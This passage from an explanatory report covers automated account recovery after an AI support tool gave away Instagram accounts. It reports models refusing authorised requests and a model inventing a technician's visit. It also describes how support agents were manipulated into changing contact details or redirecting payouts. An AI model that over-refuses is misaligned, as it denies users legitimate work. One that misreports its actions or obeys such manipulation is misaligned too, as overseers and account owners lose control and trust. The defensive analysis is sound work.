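The EU's AI Act is the least relevant to the problem. It requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, two months after Meta turned off its tool. It would have made no difference earlier, because the hackers knew they were talking to an AI and wanted to. The Act also sets cybersecurity requirements for "high-risk" systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not include general customer support.

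### The three sectors compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Would it have required Meta's missing check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines | US federal agencies | Current edition since July 2025 | Yes, if Meta had adopted them |
| FCC rules on passwords and notices | US phone companies | In force | Similar checks, but only for phone accounts |
| FCC rules on SIM changes | US phone companies | Suspended, with no date set | No, they cover phone numbers |
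| FFIEC guidance | US banks | Guidance without the force of law | No |
| US card rule on changes of address | US card issuers | In force | A similar check, but only for cards |
| New York cybersecurity rules | Financial companies licensed by the state | Fully in force since November 2025 | No |
| EU strong authentication | Payment companies in the EU | In force until the new regulation applies | A stricter check, but only for payment accounts |
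| FTC Act and 2020 order | Most US companies; Meta | In force | Only through general duties |
| State breach laws | Companies holding residents' data | In force | No, they apply afterwards |
| GDPR | Companies handling personal data in the EU | In force | Only through a general duty of security |
| NIS2 | Important industries, including social networks | Depends partly on national law | Doubtful |
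| Digital Services Act | Online services in the EU | In force | No |
| AI Act chatbot disclosure | Companies providing AI systems in the EU | Applied from August 2026 | No |

Banks and phone companies face more specific rules than platforms, partly because regulators have supervised them for decades and thefts there are easy to measure in money. Banks also have a direct financial reason to check identity, since American and European laws make them refund many unauthorised payments. A platform that gives an impostor control of a mayor's account owes the mayor no fixed sum, and owes nothing to people who acted on a false post.

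In 2020, New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Twitter and concluded that no regulator had general responsibility for the security of social media companies. It called for such a regulator, with stricter supervision of the largest platforms, but Congress has not created one.

A specific rule for platforms would have disadvantages too. General duties apply to new products without being updated, whereas the FCC's detailed rules have gone three years without a compliance date and already do not fit AI agents well. A required method can also go out of date, as text-message codes have.

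Meta also blamed a bug, rather than a decision to leave the check out. A law ordering Meta to compare the addresses would have told its engineers to build something they believed they had already built. It may be more useful to require a notice to the address already on file, as NIST and the FCC do, because the notice works even when another check has failed. If Meta had sent such notices to the owners of the 20,225 accounts, some would probably have complained within days, and Meta might not have needed six weeks to find the flaw. Meta has not explained what messages, if any, those owners received at the time of each reset.

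## How can recovery be automated without giving accounts away?

A company can safely let an AI support agent talk to locked-out customers if other software decides whether to allow a reset. Further safeguards can catch some of what that software misses, and each would have stopped some of the known takeovers. But every safeguard delays or turns away some real owners.

### An authorization check the model cannot override

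Developers often build AI agents with frameworks, ready-made code that connects a language model to tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checked the details of each action, such as which account would receive a payment, against a policy before carrying it out. A support agent built this way might be able to change email addresses without any software checking whose address it was changing.

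Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each proposed action with rules that people wrote in advance. In a test with a simulated business, a manipulated model proposed redirecting its payouts to an attacker. LangChain made the change, while ScopeGate blocked it because the attacker's account was not on the approved list. ScopeGate also blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts by an AI attacker that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. An early version had a bug that let through a payment whose amount was not a number. Meta also blamed the Instagram takeovers on a bug in a check, so a company should keep testing its checks, for example by regularly requesting that resets for its own test accounts be sent to an unregistered address.

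In account recovery, the approved list would contain the addresses that the owner registered earlier. Mellafe Zuvic argues that such a list must stay fixed throughout a conversation and that nothing the model writes should get into it. In the Instagram hackers' video, the assistant linked a new address to the account before the reset. If an agent can do that, the new address will pass a check against the addresses on file.

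Meyer and colleagues used a related safeguard on their simulated billing line. Once a caller passed the identity check, the tools worked only on that caller's account, whatever account number the model supplied. An impostor therefore couldn't pass the check as himself and then change a mayor's account.

An authorization check would have blocked the Instagram resets but not the ServiceNow attack, because that system had already misidentified the researcher as an administrator.

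The drawback is that honest customers may still not get what they need. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 135 pairs of workplace requests. The requests in each pair differed only in one fact, such as the user's permissions, that decided whether the model should carry them out. Even with full information about permissions and sources, the models failed 37% of the authorised requests on average. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the data was sensitive. The models handled both requests correctly in 49% of pairs. Software that blocked every forbidden action raised this only to 63%, because it could not make a model carry out a permitted one.

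On the simulated billing line, the agents rarely broke the access restriction but made the required account changes in only 54.8% of graded calls. The simulated callers were satisfied in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those had failed. A real owner might likewise hang up believing her account was safe again.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the tools

A company may not be able to rely on filtering out manipulative messages before the model reads them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that someone will eventually fool the model, so they require that any untrusted text it has read be unable to trigger a harmful action.

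In a simple design, the model only matches a customer's message to a fixed list of actions. For example, a shop's chatbot might send a customer who wants a new password to the settings page. For someone who is locked out, it could start the standard reset, which sends a link only to the address on file. But the agent can't help anyone whose problem is not on the list, such as an owner who has lost access to the old mailbox.

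*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a slightly more permissive design. One model reads the untrusted text and can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry an instruction. In account recovery, this model could report "lost phone" or "lost mailbox", and other software would start the right procedure. An impostor could still lie about what was lost, so the procedure for a lost mailbox would need to require strong proof.

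*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) lets the model propose changes but allows only those whose recipients, amounts and other important details appear in the user's own request. In tests on 15 mostly small models, none of 13,935 attacks succeeded. The models completed 29.0% of their tasks while under attack, compared with 50.2% without the defence.

CapLite would not have protected Instagram, because it treats the user's requests as trusted and only the documents and messages that the agent reads as untrusted. If an impostor typed in a new email address, CapLite would treat it as approved because it came from the user. Much of the research on prompt injection concerns an honest user whose agent opens a malicious email, but in a support chat the user may be the attacker.

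These designs don't always work well even for their intended purpose. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL, an earlier design in which the rules come only from the user's request, and found that it barely changed how often attacks succeeded. Progent, which limits what an agent may do, cut useful work by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. Special training of the model was the only added defence that measurably improved security.

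Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published seven months before the company discovered the Instagram flaw, advises against letting an agent act alone if, in one session, it can read untrusted input, reach sensitive systems and change things. Such an agent needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The Instagram assistant seems to have had all three abilities. Meta could argue that the address check counted as validation, but the check did not work.

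### Confirmation through an address already on file

Out-of-band confirmation means getting approval through a separate channel already registered to the account holder, such as a mailbox or phone. A code sent that way would have stopped the Instagram thefts. This method failed to protect the SEC's X account because the intruders had taken over the registered phone number.

A single registered address is weak protection even for an account with two-factor authentication. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, set up accounts on 71 websites, pretended to lose the second factor and tried to get back in. They recovered 37 of the accounts, usually with only the linked mailbox, so an intruder who controlled that mailbox could have done the same. Requiring codes from two different places, as NIST does for better-protected accounts, closes this gap unless the intruder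 controls both.

The separate channel has to be independent of the account that may have been hijacked. The AI agents in *Agents of Chaos* instead used that same Discord account for confirmation.

Registered addresses also go out of date. NIST recommends that services remind users every year to review the trusted contacts who can receive recovery codes for them. An owner who has lost access to every registered address and contact can't use this method.

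### A delay, with notice to the owner

For those owners, a service can accept weaker proof but wait before acting on it, as Google did when it held a reset link for 48 hours and alerted the owner. The owner can then cancel a request that came from someone else. The same delay would probably have saved many of the Instagram accounts, even with the broken address check. It might also have saved the SEC's account if X had sent a warning to the agency's email, because the intruder posted within minutes of getting in. A warning sent only to the stolen phone number would have been useless.

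A delay does little to protect a dormant account if its owner no longer reads the warnings. An intruder who controls the owner's mailbox can also cancel the owner's recovery request. Two days is a long time for a candidate just before an election or a city that needs to publish flood warnings. A service could reduce the harm by restoring limited access at once and blocking new posts, access to old messages and changes to contact details until the waiting period ends. This would help a private user more than the city, which still couldn't post its warnings.

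NIST accepts that recovery may involve "extended waiting times", because people should rarely need it.

### Limits on resets

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a program that could guess 100,000 times would have a 10% chance of finding it. NIST therefore requires services to limit wrong guesses. That limit would not have stopped the Instagram thieves, who received their codes by email.

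Limiting the number of resets from one internet address or device would have slowed the hackers a little, but they were already using VPNs, which make it easy to change addresses. Restricting where resets can be sent might have worked better. The hackers' video showed a public mailbox, which anyone could open, and a service could refuse to send codes to such mailboxes with little inconvenience to honest users. It could also investigate when one email address receives resets for several unrelated accounts, though thieves can easily create more mailboxes.

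Everyone in a ministry may appear to use the same internet address, so a strict limit per address could block an employee because colleagues had recently reset their passwords. An impostor can also lock a mayor out by failing on purpose until the mayor's attempts are used up. On the billing line that Meyer and colleagues simulated, a caller who had used up the attempts could still ask to speak to a person.

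### Records that someone reads

NIST requires services to record when someone adds or changes a way of signing in, and recommends recording the internet address and device involved. The software that makes the change should write the record, because a model's own report of what it did can be false. In *TACT-Bench*, for example, Mistral Large 3 invented a technician's visit.

Records would not have blocked the Instagram intruders, but they could have exposed them sooner. Meta could have counted the reset links sent each day to addresses not on the account. Meta says the system should have rejected such requests, so the count should have been zero. If the counting software had been written separately from the address check, it could have caught the bug, unless it had the same mistake.

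Keeping records is also risky, because a list of customers' locations, devices and contact details is worth stealing. Most of the ongoing cost is staff time, and a company that introduced an AI agent to reduce staffing costs may be reluctant to pay for that time.

### Referral to a trained person

Some cases need judgement, such as when a mayor's phone and laptop are stolen together. A support worker can verify the request without relying on the caller's word by calling the mayor's office on its published number or asking a known colleague to vouch for her. Manual follow-up also stopped most of the data downloads that intruders requested from Twitter in 2020.

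Referring a case to a support worker is dangerous if the worker can skip the checks that the AI agent must follow, as workers at Clorox's help desk allegedly skipped theirs. A company could require a second employee to approve any change of contact details, which New York's Department of Financial Services thought might have prevented the Twitter attack. This would roughly double the staff time for each case.

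Impostors may also try to get referred to a person if they think people are easier to fool. On the simulated billing line, agents transferred 7.6% of calls from angry customers and 4.1% of calls from calm ones, although none of the tasks required a transfer. The two groups had different tasks, so anger may not have caused the difference.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 recovery requests, 1% of them from impostors, and its check passes 95% of owners and 5% of impostors. The service gives 500 accounts to impostors and refuses 49,500 owners. Requiring a second, independent check with the same accuracy would cut the takeovers to 25 but raise the number of refused owners to about 96,500. The service would refuse about 99 more owners for each takeover it prevented.

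The share of granted requests that go to impostors is

f·b / (f·b + (1 − f)·a)

where f is the fraction of requests that are fraudulent, a is the chance that an owner passes and b is the chance that an impostor passes. With the single check, this is about 0.05%. If half of all requests are fraudulent, as might happen for prominent accounts, it rises to 5% with exactly the same check.

| Fraudulent requests | Checks | Takeovers | Owners refused | Granted requests that go to impostors |
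|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One | 500 | 49,500 | 0.05% |
| 1% | Two | 25 | 96,525 | 0.003% |
| 50% | One | 25,000 | 25,000 | 5% |
| 50% | Two | 1,250 | 48,750 | 0.28% |

When half the requests are fraudulent, the additional check turns away one more owner for each takeover it prevents, compared with 99 when 1% are fraudulent. A check that would be unreasonably strict for ordinary users can therefore be worthwhile for officials.

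Real checks can be much worse than the one in this example. Amft and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 20% of people forgot the answers to their security questions within six months, while acquaintances guessed the answers in 17% of attempts. If 1% of a million recovery requests were fraudulent, those rates would result in 1,700 takeovers and 198,000 owners being refused. Strangers would usually guess less well than acquaintances, but a politician's first school may be listed in an online biography.

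Two checks are also rarely independent, since an intruder who carries out a SIM swap can receive text-message codes and also get into an email account that can be reset by text. Adding the second check would then lock out more owners without doing much to stop the intruder.

If everyone who failed the single check went to a human support desk, the desk would receive 49,500 owners and 9,500 impostors, raising the impostors' share from 1% to about 16%. At 15 minutes each, the cases would take about 14,750 hours, or roughly eight people working full time for a year. If the impostors succeeded as often as the Princeton callers did, in 39 of 50 attempts, the desk would give away 7,410 accounts, almost fifteen times as many as the automated check. This is not a forecast, but the desk needs a stricter check than the program because a higher proportion of its cases would come from impostors.

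### Owners who cannot get back in

Strict checks harm people who have done nothing wrong, sometimes permanently. Amft and colleagues never got back into 34 of their 71 accounts. They also read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offered two-factor authentication. About a quarter of the sites gave no public information on what to do after losing the second factor, and others gave wrong or outdated instructions. A small business that loses its account can lose customers, and anyone can lose years of photographs.

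Hijacking victims need account recovery too. After a takeover, the thief's email address may be the one on file, so a strict check will pass the thief and refuse the owner. A service can reduce this danger by keeping the old address for some weeks after any change and letting whoever controls it reverse the change. However, an intruder who has taken over the old mailbox could use the same feature.

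Automation seems to have helped some of these people. Meta reported in December 2025 that the relative success rate of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada, and credited AI with making recovery faster and simpler. A relative rise of that size would take a rate of 30%, for example, to more than 39%. Meta did not publish the actual rate or say how many impostors got through. Still, a company that shut down its recovery tools would leave many owners without help to stop a smaller number of thieves.

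Lockouts can also weaken security. For example, SEC staff who had trouble signing in got X to turn off two-factor authentication. A stricter sign-in rule protects officials only if they have a practical way to regain access after losing a key.

### Separate treatment for official accounts

Official accounts attract more impostors, and a false post from one can harm people other than its owner. Services should therefore use different recovery rules for them. IDPro says more generally that the right balance between security and convenience depends on the threat.

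For an official account, an AI support agent could be allowed to explain the process and start a standard reset, but not to change contact details. The service could require codes from two separate places and a waiting period. In emergencies, it could offer a faster route through a contact the public body had named in advance. Human support workers would have to follow the same rules.

Some companies already offer extra protection to people at high risk. Google's Advanced Protection Program, which anyone can join, requires a passkey or security key at sign-in and adds extra steps to account recovery. Meta's Facebook Protect program required some politicians, journalists and human rights defenders to use two-factor authentication. A similar requirement for official Instagram accounts would probably have blocked the support-tool method.

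These programmes miss officials who never join or whom the company fails to identify. The United States alone has roughly half a million elected officials, many of them on school boards and town councils, and some use personal accounts for public business. A company could ask election authorities and public bodies for lists of officials, but it would still have to check that a request to register an account came from the official. Otherwise an impostor could register a hijacked account and get the extra protection.

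Officials can help protect their own accounts by using passkeys. A passkey is a digital key stored on a phone, computer or security key, and the owner usually unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Like a separate security key, it does not work on a copied sign-in page. Meta introduced passkeys on Facebook and Messenger in 2025.

A passkey does not protect an account if a support desk will remove it for a stranger. None of the 1,303 websites that Amft and colleagues studied offered a security key as a recovery method. The best precaution is to register two keys and store one somewhere safe, so that someone who loses one does not need account recovery. A public body could give the keys to two employees and replace the keys when either employee leaves.

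A phone number lock, such as Verizon's, helps protect any account that still accepts codes by text, as long as nobody can talk the phone company into removing it. If the owner has to sign in to the company's app to remove the lock, a thief can't remove it with just a forged identity card like the one used in the SEC case. But an owner who has lost both the phone and the app password will wait longer for a replacement SIM card. Officials can avoid depending on the lock by deleting their phone number from accounts that allow other recovery methods.

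Dormant accounts need a different solution, because their owners are unlikely to take these precautions. In 2023 Google announced that it would delete personal accounts left unused for two years, partly because they were much less likely to have two-factor authentication. When an official account's old posts are part of the public record, a platform could keep them visible but block sign-ins, new posts and automated recovery. It would reopen the account only after confirming a written request with the responsible public body. Someone would have to tell the platform when an official left office, and a politician who returned after an election defeat might wait several days to use the account again.
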